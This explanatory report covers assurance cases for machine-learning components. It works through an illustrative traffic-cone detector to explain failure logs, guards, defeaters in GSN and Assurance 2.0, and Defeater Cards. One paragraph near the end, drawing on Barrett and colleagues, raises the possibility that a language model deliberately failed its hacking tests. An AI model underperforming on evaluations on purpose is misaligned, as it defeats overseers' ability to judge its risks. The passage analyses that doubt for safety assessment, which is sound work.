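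Incident reports alone can't give a failure rate, because they don't show how many times the car drove past a cone without trouble. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed. If the car fails to detect a cone but happens to pass it with half a metre to spare, there may be no record of the failure.

Commercial aviation has a legal framework for promptly reporting and investigating all incidents as well as accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

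### What goes into the AMLAS logs

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a learned component. Its six stages together yield 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component.

| Stage | Main evidence | Example for the cone detector |
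|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings; the component's safety requirements | How far away the car must detect a cone |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, checked by experts or in simulation | 95% of frames in every listed condition |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of how the team produced them | A count of images with low sun |
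| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | Why the team chose version 4.2 |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have not seen; the verification log | Results for cones against low sun |
| 6. Deployment | The erroneous behaviour log; tests in the complete system | How the car copes with missed cones |

Counter-evidence can turn up well before verification. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the check at stage 3 finds too few images with heavy rain, and also finds German signs that aren't used on British roads.

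Under the 2021 guidance, test results, including failures, go into a separate document from the verification log. In the log, the team has to record its verification strategy: which tests it ran, why it ran each one, and with what limits and settings. It also has to record how it kept the verification data away from the developers and, if it used mathematical proof, which techniques it chose and why.

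Known and expected failures belong in the erroneous behaviour log. Before deployment, the team uses its test results to predict what kinds of wrong outputs the component will produce, so that engineers can design a response. Once the system is in use, the team adds the wrong outputs that monitoring identifies, along with the model's internal states at the time. The team also logs faulty inputs from other parts of the system.

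The word "characteristics" matters because an entry that gave only the error rate would not show whether errors are scattered or persist from frame to frame. In one example from the guidance, a pedestrian detector must reach 80% accuracy but cannot do so for every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. That works for scattered errors, but not for the cone detector in low sun, which misses most of the cones frame after frame.

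The version that Paterson and colleagues published in 2025 replaces the erroneous behaviour log in stage 6 with a deployment assumptions log, which covers assumptions about, for example, the hardware, the sensors and the inputs the model is likely to receive. The assumption that the lens is clean would fit there, but a known failure with a clean lens has no obvious place, so a team using this version would do well to keep an erroneous behaviour log too. The list of documents also renames the verification log "verification data justification", although the text still uses the old name.

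### Responding to a confirmed failure

The team can repair the component, narrow the claim, add a guard or withdraw the claim. It can also combine these.

Repair works best when the team knows which inputs cause the errors. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector that performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by people. Further training on ordinary bicycle images raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 on a scale of 100. Giving extra weight to images that matched the error group raised it to 33.6. The team then needs fresh scenarios for the retest, as it would after any retraining.

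Narrowing the claim is easy on paper, but if the car can't detect the new limit, the assurance case stays true while the car keeps driving beyond that limit. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The narrower claim is useful in practice only with the light sensor and, as Tate's example of the bored operator suggests, a driver who is paying attention.

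A guard leaves the component as it is and limits the harm from its failures. Withdrawal is the right response if the team can't determine which conditions the component fails in, or if excluding those conditions would leave too few for the component to be useful.

### The cone detector on wet nights

Road crews do much of their work at night, so suppose the developers want a second claim, for night driving in dry weather or light rain, with the same requirement of 95% of frames within 100 metres. The detector fails on 14 of 500 night approaches, and 12 of those failures are in rain.

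The team first replays the recorded frames through the same version of the software. The detector misses the cones again, so a temporary computer fault did not cause the first miss. A second person confirms that the labels are right. The team then sets up cones on a closed track with sprinklers. The detector fails on 13 of 20 new approaches, which confirms the failure.

Next, the team maps the boundary by varying the light and the water separately. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reports the cone.

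| | Daylight | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Wet road, no rain falling | 98% | 96% | 81% |
| Light rain | 97% | 95% | 78% |

Falling rain is a minor factor. The detector does almost as badly on a wet road after the rain has stopped, probably because the asphalt reflects the headlights. If the team had excluded only "rain at night", the claim would still have covered wet roads for hours after every shower.

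The team restricts the new claim to dry roads. It excludes even wet roads at dusk, because 95% and 96% are too close to the requirement. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the same kind of mapping with fog. They increase the fog until the stop-sign detector no longer meets its requirement, at 0.5 on their scale, and compare that level with the fog they expect in normal operation.

### Cutting out failures after the fact

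The restriction to dry roads is justified because the failure recurred on new approaches. Without checking for recurrence, the team could exclude failures until its results looked perfect and learn nothing about the detector.

Suppose a detector fails at random on 0.4% of approaches, whatever the conditions. The team runs 3,000 scenarios, 30 in each of 100 conditions, and gets 12 failures spread over 11 conditions. It removes those 11 conditions from the claim. The other 89 now have 2,670 passes and no failures, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of about 0.11% on the failure rate. The true rate is still 0.4%, so the team should expect about 11 failures in another 2,670 approaches under the same 89 conditions.

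The claim now describes where the failures happened to occur. The AMLAS guidance warns that developers who can see the verification data are likely to find ways around specific samples instead of improving the model in general. People who write claims can also work around specific samples, by changing the claim and leaving the model as it is.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show that a pattern produced by chance can look large. They searched for patterns in a language model's errors on some of 115 questions about documents, then checked those patterns on the rest. In the first set, 20 of 34 question properties were associated with a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the error rate. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffled the properties among the questions and repeated the comparison. Only one of the 20 differences,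 at 36 points, stood out from the shuffled results, and it shrank to 5 points on the remaining questions.

The check also misses many real patterns. In simulations of audits this small, a true difference of 15 points passed all the checks less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be between 36 and 47 points, depending on the audit, to have an 80% chance of passing.

How much evidence a team needs depends on what it plans to do with the pattern. A suspicion is enough to keep the car off wet roads at night. But if the team wants to exclude the wet-road failures and claim a lower failure rate elsewhere, it needs to confirm the pattern on fresh data and then retest the remaining conditions. Either way, the original failures should stay in the record.

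### A guard for wet nights

Even if the claim covers only dry roads, the car will sometimes be on the highway when a shower starts. The team therefore adds a guard with a light sensor, a sensor that measures water on the road, and a simple rule that slows the car to 40 km/h if the road is wet at dusk or night.

At that speed, with one second of delay and gentle braking on wet asphalt, the car needs about 36 metres to stop. The detector now has to find the cone at 36 metres instead of 100. That should be easier, but it is a new claim, and the team has to test it on wet roads at night.

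The guard itself needs evidence on several points:

- **It recognises wet roads.** The tests have to include thin films of water, spray from trucks and a dirty sensor.
- **It acts early enough.** Slowing from 80 to 40 km/h takes about 96 metres, including the delay. The guard has to trigger at least 132 metres before the first cone if the car is to have its 36 metres left.
- **It doesn't fail for the same reason as the detector.** A guard that used the same camera to look for wet asphalt might be blinded by the same reflections.
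- **It rarely triggers on dry roads.** A car that slows to 40 km/h on a highway for no reason may cause a rear-end collision.

The guard's required performance can be surprisingly high. Suppose a third of all approaches are at night and 15% of those are on wet roads, so wet nights make up 5% of approaches. If the guard overlooks 2% of these, one approach in a thousand is on a wet night without protection. In the worst case, the detector fails on all of these unprotected approaches and uses up the entire allowance of one failure in a thousand in the car's safety case.

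If the guard also triggers on 10% of dry nights, more than a third of its interventions at night are unnecessary. Making it less sensitive would reduce these false alarms, but the guard would miss more wet roads.

### Other kinds of guard

The guard for wet nights is what Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call an environmental guard, because it monitors the conditions around the component. It does not need to recognise cones, so it is relatively easy to build and test. However, it reacts only to conditions that somebody has listed.

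A health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the component. One technique makes many slightly altered copies of an image, mainly changing the features that most influence the prediction, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. If the prediction often changes, the guard treats it as unreliable. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against using this technique to recognise unfamiliar surroundings, because the component may make the same wrong prediction for every copy.

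A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against limits. For example, it could reject a cone that appears to move at 60 km/h, or raise an alarm if a standing cone vanishes between two frames. It can't detect an error that looks normal, such as when the detector never reports a cone, because the output is the same as on an empty road.

When a guard triggers, the car can slow down, correct its course or stop. Engineers can build and check these responses with conventional methods. Showing that the guard triggers at the right times is harder. For obvious differences, such as darkness, bench tests of a sensor may provide much of the evidence. For subtle differences, Bloomfield and colleagues expect to need trials and simulation, with test data that is more diverse, and possibly more extensive, than the data for the AI component itself.

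### Relying on the AI component as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a system's safety should depend on its AI components as little as possible. They start with the limits of testing. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same number again without failing is only about 50%. The most serious failures of commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and testing one aircraft for that long would take about 115,000 years.

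Aircraft can meet this standard because engineers understand the design well enough to justify confidence that it has few or no faults. A feasible amount of testing then adds to that confidence. Nobody has a comparable understanding of the millions of learned weights in a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to place trust in simpler parts that engineers understand, and to arrange them so that the system stays safe when the AI component is wrong.

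Their best example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone strays. The AI that flies the drone can then perform poorly without making the drone unsafe.

Cars are a harder case, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. A guard that checks whether the planned path is clear needs a model of what is on the road, which usually comes from another learned detector. In their words, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model" of the world. The guard may therefore be as hard to assure as the component it protects.

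One option is a cruder guard, such as automatic emergency braking based on simple sensors. But it covers only some hazards, and braking isn't always the right response. The guard may also react to safe manoeuvres. The main software then has to avoid them, so the guard makes the car less useful even when it never triggers.

A guard that blocks too much can also look better than it is. When Sahu and Carlan added a monitor to their stop-sign recogniser, the miss rate in synthetic snow fell from 32.6% to 7.9% *among the images that the monitor let through*. A monitor that rejected nearly every snowy image could achieve the same figure. The record should therefore include how often a guard blocks the component and how often it does so unnecessarily.

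Another option is to use several different detectors and take the majority answer. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible to validate. For example, all five detectors may miss a toppled cone if none of their training sets includes one.

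The case for relying less on AI is therefore strongest where a guard can work without learned perception. The wet-road guard works this way, and evidence about it can be much stronger than evidence about the detector. But it protects road crews only against a failure that the team has already found. For unknown failures, the car still depends on the detector and on more general guards, such as emergency braking, so the team has to keep searching for counter-evidence after adding the guard.

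## How counter-evidence changes an argument

The team has now logged the failures on wet nights, but the assurance case stays the same until somebody works out which part of the argument they affect. A defeater, or stated reason for doubt, links the failures to that part.

### What a defeater attacks

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) uses "rebutting defeater" for a reason why a claim can't be true, and "undermining defeater" for a reason why a statement about the evidence would be wrong. The institute's *Perfect Argument* (2015) adds doubts about inferences, usually called undercutting defeaters.

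The track test gives the cone team a rebutting defeater for the claim that the detector works at night in light rain. The detector failed on 13 of 20 approaches on a wet road at night, so the claim is false, however many other tests the detector has passed.

Labelling errors could be an undermining defeater for the daytime results in light rain. If the people who labelled the images skipped every cone they couldn't make out through the drops on the lens, the detector's misses on those cones weren't counted, and its score of 97% is too high. The detector may still meet the requirement of 95%, but nobody will know until somebody corrects the labels.

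Undercutting is harder to spot because the evidence itself can be good. One sub-claim in the cone case is that the detector reaches 95% when a barrier or another cone hides part of the cone. Suppose the test report is accurate, but the barrier hid the bottom of the cone in every test. On a real site, a warning sign may hide the top, so the sub-claim doesn't follow from the test results.

The team's next step depends on which part of the argument the counter-evidence challenges. A rebutting defeater means that the detector or the claim has to change. With the other two kinds, the claim may still be true, so the team needs better evidence before it retrains anything. Reviewers can easily challenge the wrong part. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) warns against challenging evidence that is valid in its own right when the fault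 lies in the inference from it. For example, if a reviewer marked the report on half-hidden cones as unreliable, someone might spend a week rechecking correct labels.

The same standard uses these terms inconsistently. In its advice to reviewers, "undercutting" means an attack on the reasoning. In its example, someone infers that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, but the inference fails because the road is private. In a later chapter, "undercutting" means any challenge that consists of a piece of evidence, and "rebuttal" means one that consists of an argued claim. A footnote notes the mismatch and says the next version will resolve it. Until then, reviewers should write down exactly what they are attacking and not rely on the label.

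### Where doubts come from

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sort defeaters by their source instead. They searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 that contained both a safety argument and defeaters, but many of the papers they found had only part of an argument and no defeaters. The search and the arguments the team had written for small drones together yielded six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently coded each distinct defeater, then merged overlapping codes until seven categories remained.

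| Category | Source of the doubt | Example for the cone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | A flaw in the reasoning | The average is 96%, so the detector must also be good in low sun |
| Contextual | Faults, human error or surroundings that break an assumption | A mechanic refits the camera at a slightly wrong angle |
| Evidence validity | Poor data, tests or measures | The test drives include no faded cones |
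| Requirements | A missing, wrong, vague, outdated or inconsistent requirement | 100 metres is too short for braking on wet asphalt |
| Structural | A weakness in the system's design | One fuse protects both the camera and the guard's sensors |
| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Somebody covers the cones with stickers |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, randomness, or something nobody foresaw | Nobody has tested the detector under dark bridges |

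Wording counter-evidence as an exception to a claim is a useful way to search for more exceptions. For example, a drone's battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight *unless* the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

The taxonomy works best as a checklist. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, that the categories overlap, and that a list drawn from published cases may steer reviewers towards familiar problems. They applied the taxonomy to one new case, for a system that authorises drone flights, and left user studies for future work, so there is no evidence yet that it helps reviewers find more defeaters. It covers learned components only briefly, as one type of evidence problem, with the example of a wind model whose training data lacked the wind patterns around tall buildings.

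Some of Gohar and colleagues' examples also need care. One, listed under "gambler's fallacy", is the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. Those flights are evidence of safety if they were representative and independent, but they only put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, which is far too weak for most safety claims.

### Drawing a challenge

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way to draw assurance arguments. It shows claims as rectangles called goals and evidence as circles called solutions. Arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it, and an optional "strategy" explains the step between them.

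Before 2021, Goal Structuring Notation had few ways to record disagreement. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's presentation *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links the new "dialectic extension" to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The extension adds only two marks, a dashed arrow meaning "challenges" and a large X meaning "defeated".

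The challenging elements are ordinary goals and solutions with labels such as CG1 and CSn1. *Dialectic Extension*, a manual page for a program that draws GSN diagrams, calls them counter-goals and counter-solutions. A counter-solution cites counter-evidence directly, while a counter-goal makes a claim that needs its own evidence before the challenge is complete. Either can challenge any element or arrow in the diagram.

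Suppose the cone team had drafted its case for night driving before the track test, with evidence for rain from a simulator:

```
G1  At night, the detector meets the 95% requirement
    in dry weather and in light rain
 |
S1  Argue separately for each kind of weather
 |
 +-- G2  It meets the requirement in dry weather
 |    +-- Sn1  Results of recorded night drives
 |
 +-- G3  It meets the requirement in light rain
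      +-- Sn2  Results of simulated night drives
```

After the track test, the branch for rain looks like this:

```
 +-- G3  It meets the requirement in light rain   [X]
      |   <- - CSn1  Track test: failed on 13 of 20
      |              approaches on a wet road at night
      |
      +-[X]- Sn2  Results of simulated night drives
         ^
         +- - CG1  The simulator leaves out the
                   reflections from wet asphalt
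                   +-- CSn2  Comparison of simulated
                             and real images
```

CSn1 rebuts the claim. CG1 challenges only the inference from the simulation results to the claim, because the results accurately report what happened in the simulator. CG1 also explains how a detector that fails on the track could pass in simulation, so the team knows not to use the same simulator for the retest.

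The diagram doesn't determine what happens to G1. Here the answer is easy because G1 includes light rain. In general, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group leaves experts to judge how far defeat spreads. In its example, the product's design, the development process and field experience all support a claim. If counter-evidence defeats the field experience, experts may decide that the claim still stands with weaker support. The group expects that a strong challenge will more often lead the team to redraw the argument. The old version, with its crosses, can then stay in the diagram, on a hidden layer or in the version history.

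### Confidence by removing doubts

Some engineers build the whole argument out of defeaters. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, builds on an idea from Francis Bacon in 1620, that people can establish a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. The resulting method is called eliminative argumentation, and it defines confidence as the absence of doubt. An engineer states a claim, lists everything that could make it false, and gives evidence that removes each item.

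For the lens washer on the cone team's car, such an argument might run:

- **Claim:** the washer keeps the lens clean enough for the detector.
- **Unless** the tank is empty. A level sensor stops the car from starting a trip without fluid.
- **Unless** the nozzle freezes. A heater kept it open in tests at −20 °C.
- **Unless** dried insects stick to the glass. *Still open.*

With this approach, another thousand clean washes in mild weather would add nothing, because none of them addresses the doubt about insects. The method directs effort to the remaining doubt. To show progress, Goodenough and colleagues propose reporting the number of doubts removed out of the number identified, which they call Baconian probability.

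The weak point of an eliminative argument is its list of doubts. An author who lists three doubts and removes all three gets a full score, even if the washer's pump tends to fail after a year and the list omits this. A positive argument can have the same gap, but its author at least has to explain why the parts of the argument are sufficient for the claim. An eliminative argument likewise needs a reasoned claim that its list covers every way the washer could fail.

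Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer positive arguments but allow eliminative ones inside them. They attach an "exact defeater", whose claim is the precise opposite of the one it points to. Someone arguing that a newly installed light works would attach "the light is faulty" and then have to rule out a faulty bulb, a faulty switch and faulty wiring, because any one of these would make the light faulty.

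### What an open defeater does in Assurance 2.0

GSN relies on expert judgement to decide how defeat spreads through an argument, and Assurance 2.0 replaces most of that judgement with fixed rules. Each claim has the value true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the argument for the claim is incomplete or in dispute, though the claim itself may well be true.

A claim that rests on other claims counts as true only if every one of them is true, and otherwise it is unsupported. An ordinary defeater acts on the claim it attacks, or on the claim just above if it attacks a piece of evidence or a reasoning step:

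- If the team has shown the defeater to be false, the argument stands as if nobody had raised it.
- If the team has shown the defeater to be true, the claim under attack becomes unsupported.
- If nobody has investigated the defeater, the claim also becomes unsupported.

If a reviewer attaches the defeater "the barrier hid the bottom of the cone in every test" to the report on half-hidden cones, the sub-claim about half-hidden cones immediately becomes unsupported, and so does the detector's top claim. The sub-claims about dry daylight and light rain remain true. But the car's safety case relies on the detector's top claim, so every claim on the path to "the car is acceptably safe" also becomes unsupported.

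When a sub-claim fails, the claim it supports becomes unsupported but is not necessarily false. An argument of the form "if these sub-claims hold, the claim holds" doesn't establish that the claim fails when a sub-claim does, and inferring this is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, the guard may still work even if its sensor tests turn out to be worthless.

Counter-evidence can make a claim false directly. Bloomfield and colleagues count a claim as false if a sound measurement that was meant to support it strongly contradicts it instead. The 13 failures on the track therefore make "it meets the requirement in light rain" false, and G1 above it merely unsupported. Anyone who reads G1 can see that it is false too, but the software that applies the rules doesn't interpret the wording of claims. (That software, a prototype called Clarissa, couldn't yet handle false claims at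 all when the report came out in 2024.)

### Following a defeater to its end

A defeater may start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody then has to either dismiss it or turn it into a specific claim and investigate. To investigate the half-hidden cones, the team films 400 new approaches in which a sign or a sandbag hides the top of the cone.

If the detector easily meets the requirement on these approaches, the team has refuted the defeater. The top claim becomes true again, and the defeater stays in the case as a comment so that the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. According to *Defeater Cards* (2026), reasons matter most when a team dismisses a defeater, because reviewers need to be able to check those reasons.

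Suppose instead that the detector reports only 70% of these cones. This confirms the defeater, and the team has to repair the detector, the car or the argument. For example, the team might retrain the detector on cones with hidden tops and test it on new ones. After the repair, the defeater no longer applies and the team can mark it as addressed. The team should also describe the original problem and the fix, because the old objection may make no sense next to the new argument.

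The team can also challenge the counter-evidence. Perhaps the people who labelled the new images drew boxes around completely invisible cones, so no detector could have scored much above 70%. Such a challenge is a defeater of a defeater. It must contain a new concern, since answering "the claim is false" with "no, it isn't" only restates the original claim. Usually, as here, the concern is about something in the argument *for* the defeater.

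Even if the objection to the labels is correct, the top claim remains blocked. The objection leaves the figure of 70% unsupported, so the hidden-top defeater is an open doubt again, and an open doubt blocks the claim just as a confirmed one does. (Bloomfield and colleagues are looser in their introduction and count the original defeater as refuted.) The team still has to show that the detector *works* on cones with hidden tops, by correcting the labels and counting again.

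A reply to an objection can cover only part of it. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A reviewer objects that any of them might soon fail. The electrician replies that the bulb is an LED, which lasts for years. Nobody has examined how long the switch or the wiring will last, so the objection stays open and the top claim stays unsupported. It would be sensible to change the claim "the light is OK" to say for how long.

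### One doubt against a whole case

The Assurance 2.0 rule is harsh, which is an advantage when failures are serious. Under this rule, the detector's failure on wet nights leaves the top claim unsupported until somebody deals with it. An average score could hide that failure. If an assessor scored ten sub-claims out of 100, nine scores of 98 and a 20 for wet nights would give the detector an average of about 90. A manager could easily approve a car with that score, even though the nine good results would not make the road crew any safer on wet nights.

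But the rule applies equally to every doubt, however minor. A reviewer who suspects a typing error in a table blocks the case as much as the 13 failures do. The rules also don't require a defeater to be relevant to its target. And a team can't expect to refute every doubt. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group point out that somebody can always think of another undercutting objection to an argument that falls short of strict proof, and every argument about a learned detector falls short of it.

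Defeaters can instead lower confidence by degrees, without blocking the case. *Certus* (2025), a language for describing how confidence combines in an assurance case, treats belief in a defeater as a matter of degree, so a weak doubt lowers confidence only slightly. However, if the assessor underrates a serious doubt, it too lowers confidence only slightly, and nobody has to answer it.

The objection about trivial doubts is weaker than it looks, because a trivial doubt usually has a short answer. Somebody checks the table, finds no error and writes that down. The rule is also meant for a finished case. During development, most of the argument will be unsupported most of the time, and engineers can use the open defeaters as a to-do list without treating them all as equally urgent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest ranking defeaters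 by how much they affect confidence in the top claim, how much they would damage the argument's logic, how likely they are to prove right, and how much effort they would take to resolve.

The difficult doubts are the ones that are reasonable, improbable and impossible to remove.

### Accepting a residual doubt

Besides refuting counter-evidence or repairing the argument, Assurance 2.0 sometimes lets engineers accept the remaining risk. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system designed to survive two faults. The engineers have good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, but three faults could still occur. They estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, then multiply these estimates to get the risk. If the risk is too high, they go back to the design. Otherwise they may accept it, as long as they do so consciously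 and record the decision in the case.

The cone team might use this for cones that workers have hung jackets over. Suppose the team gives up on testing every kind of jacket and estimates from site visits that the car meets such a cone in one approach in 50,000. In the worst case, where the detector fails every time, this adds 0.00002 to the failure rate, or 2% of the car's allowance of one failure in a thousand approaches. The team could reasonably accept that.

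It could not accept wet nights in the same way. They make up 5% of approaches, and if the detector fails on 13 in 20 of them with no guard in place, those failures come to more than thirty times the allowance.

Under the rules, an accepted residual doubt counts as *false*, just like a refuted one. The claim it attacked becomes true again, and the claims above it may too, although nobody has learned anything new about the detector. A reader who looks only at the values can't tell a case whose authors answered fifty doubts from one whose authors accepted them. Fifty doubts the size of the one about jackets would together use up the car's whole allowance, even though each looked negligible when the team accepted it, so the team has to keep a running total.

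Applying the rules still takes judgement. People decide whether a doubt is relevant, whether a test result contradicts a claim strongly enough to treat the claim as false, and whether an estimate such as one in 50,000 is good enough to rely on. They also decide when to stop looking for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby want the search to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to use the system, so somebody has to judge which doubts are credible. They recommend that the evaluators finish by writing down how they understand the system and its issues, what they think of the case and what they have decided.

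Some assurance cases for language models provide much less evidence on which to base a judgement. Barrett and colleagues examine a draft case that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to help attackers. A reviewer can object that the model may have failed its hacking tests on purpose. This objection is an undercutting defeater, and it leaves the top claim unsupported even if the test results are accurate. It is hard to refute because deliberate failure is hard to detect. To accept it as a residual doubt, the developers would need to estimate how likely deliberate failure is, and they have no equivalent of site visits on which to base that estimate. They may do better to repair the case with an argument that assumes the model *can* help attackers and relies on safeguards to stop it.

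## What each entry in the record contains

In a GSN diagram, a dashed arrow and a cross show only that somebody challenged a claim. An engineer who joins the project two years later also needs to know which version of the detector failed, how wet the road was, and why the team accepted the risk. These details won't fit in the diagram.

### Defeater Cards

Gohar and colleagues followed their taxonomy with *Defeater Cards* (2026), which presents a form for documenting one defeater at a time. They reviewed 46 papers on assurance cases and related problems, such as documenting AI models, and drew on their own experience writing safety cases. This gave them 16 criteria for good documentation under five themes: where the doubt came from, who examined it, why it matters and where it applies, how good the response is, and how the debate about it went.

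The form has a block of metadata and six questions. One of the two worked examples covers a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The drone avoids other aircraft by combining their radio position reports with data from its own radar and camera. When these sources disagree, it may alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it.

| Part of the card | What it holds | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
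| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | Evidence validity; version 1.0; March 2025; open |
| What | The claim or evidence in doubt, the doubt itself, its source | The drone may not reliably identify all nearby hazards; simulated trials and real flights |
| Why | Reasons, assumptions, severity | Combining sensors can amplify errors they share; moderate to high |
| Who | Tools, and people's expertise without their names | Safety assurance, machine perception, flight regulation |
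| When | Trigger, frequency, phase of the project | Glare or partial cloud; 15% of 100 missions; operational testing |
| Where | Component and operating conditions | Sensor-combining software; daytime, mixed visibility |
| How | Response, evidence that it works, its limits, remaining risk | Keep the camera from pointing near the sun; may still miss aircraft |

One of the 16 criteria is a link to the version in which the defeater came up, but the card's "version" field gives the defeater's own version. A team that uses the cards for a learned component should add a field for the component's version, because a failure in version 4.2 may not occur in version 4.3.

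### Checking the drone card

The drone card has an entry in almost every field, but some of the entries appear inconsistent. In two of eight test flights, the drone delayed evasive action by more than 1.5 seconds, which the card counts as violating a two-second limit. A delay of 1.6 seconds is within that limit, unless it is added to the normal reaction time, which the card omits.

Two flights in eight is 25%, while the frequency field lists 15% of 100 missions. Chance could explain the difference, because at a rate of 15%, about a third of all sets of eight flights would include at least two affected ones. But a reader can't tell whether the eight flights are among the 100 missions, or whether the two figures count the same thing.

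The mitigation is a bigger problem. Different fields of the card list partly hidden objects, radar clutter, badly calibrated sensors, glare and cloud as causes, but keeping the camera away from the sun deals only with glare. The evidence for this mitigation is that results varied little over 50 flights and agreed well with manual labels. A drone that always reacted too late could also show little variation, and neither figure shows how many aircraft the drone missed.

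The card also has smaller problems. It attaches the defeater to claim C3.2, but the accompanying text attaches it to G1.2, so somebody looking up objections to G1.2 might miss the card. The mitigation is described as "not available on all airframes", which could mean that some drones lack it or that all of them do. The status, "open", is correct.

The other worked example is a DNA circuit that should register the order in which molecules arrive. It failed consistently when its toeholds, the short strands that start each reaction, were 6 or 7 units long. The card's status is "mitigated", although the fix sets the toehold length to between 5 and 7 units, which includes the lengths that failed. The fix also standardises the input concentrations, which may be what helped.

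Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards, for seven systems, but they discuss only these two. They leave user trials for later, so nobody knows yet whether teams with cards find more problems than teams without them. The form does make it harder to enter a useless defeater, because the author has to name a trigger and a component. Gohar and colleagues found several defeaters in the literature that amounted to "unless it doesn't work". But the two examples show that a complete form can still be wrong. A reviewer could catch much of this by writing down which part of the mitigation deals with each trigger.

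### A pass and a failure under one claim

A passed test needs as much documentation as a failure. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to Attestations* (2024) describes a machine-readable format for stating that software meets security requirements. Each claim has a list of evidence and a list of counter-evidence, and entries in both lists have the same fields, including a description, the data, an author, a reviewer, a creation date and an optional expiry date.

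In the guide's example, the claim is that all of a company's developers have passed a security course, but according to the reasoning beside it, only 70% are trained. The claim is false as worded, though the reasoning lets a reader see this immediately.

Test results for a learned component need a few more fields. Suppose the cone team had drafted a single claim, C4, that the detector meets its 95% requirement in light rain by day and by night. The table shows two entries from the track tests. All the values are illustrative.

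| Field | Entry 17: pass by day | Entry 18: failure at night |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | C4 (supports it) | C4 (counts against it) |
| Component and data version | Detector 4.2, training set 11, camera model B | Same |
| Scenario and conditions | Closed track, sprinklers, 80 km/h; 60 approaches at midday | Same track, sprinklers and speed; 60 approaches after dark, headlights dipped |
| Pass criterion | With 95% confidence, the detector reports the cone in at least 95% of frames within 100 metres | Same |
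| Result | 2,619 of 2,700 frames (97%) | 2,106 of 2,700 frames (78%) |
| Uncertainty | Lower bound 95.7%; sprinklers may differ from rain | Upper bound 82%; sprinklers may differ from rain |
| Origin | Developers' test team, plan 9, log 212 | Same team and plan, log 213 |
| Reviewer | Engineer from another team | Same |
| What would invalidate it | Labellers skipped cones blurred by drops | Headlights out of adjustment; labels on invisible cones |
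| Response | None needed | Restrict night driving to dry roads; add a guard |

The two tests differ only in the light, so together they narrow down the cause as neither could alone. If the day result were in a report to customers and the night result in a list of software bugs, few people would compare them.

The version field should also cover settings that change how the component behaves, which people who test language models often leave out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those with full text gave the evaluation date. Many recent models can reason step by step before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on these models reported which setting was used. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a failure would recur with the setting changed.

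The bounds in the uncertainty field come from the spread across the 60 approaches, because the 2,700 frames aren't independent. The field must also describe in writing the uncertainty about how closely the sprinklers imitate rain, which can't be calculated from these frames.

The origin of a result matters because different testers often get different results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5%.

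The entry needs a condition that would invalidate it as well as an expiry date. CycloneDX's expiry date suits a training certificate, but a detector's result can become worthless as soon as somebody fits a different camera. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, similarly requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For entry 17, the team names the most likely flaw, skipped labels, in advance, so that if somebody later confirms that flaw, nobody has to argue about whether the 97% still counts.

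### Failed runs, dismissed challenges and old versions

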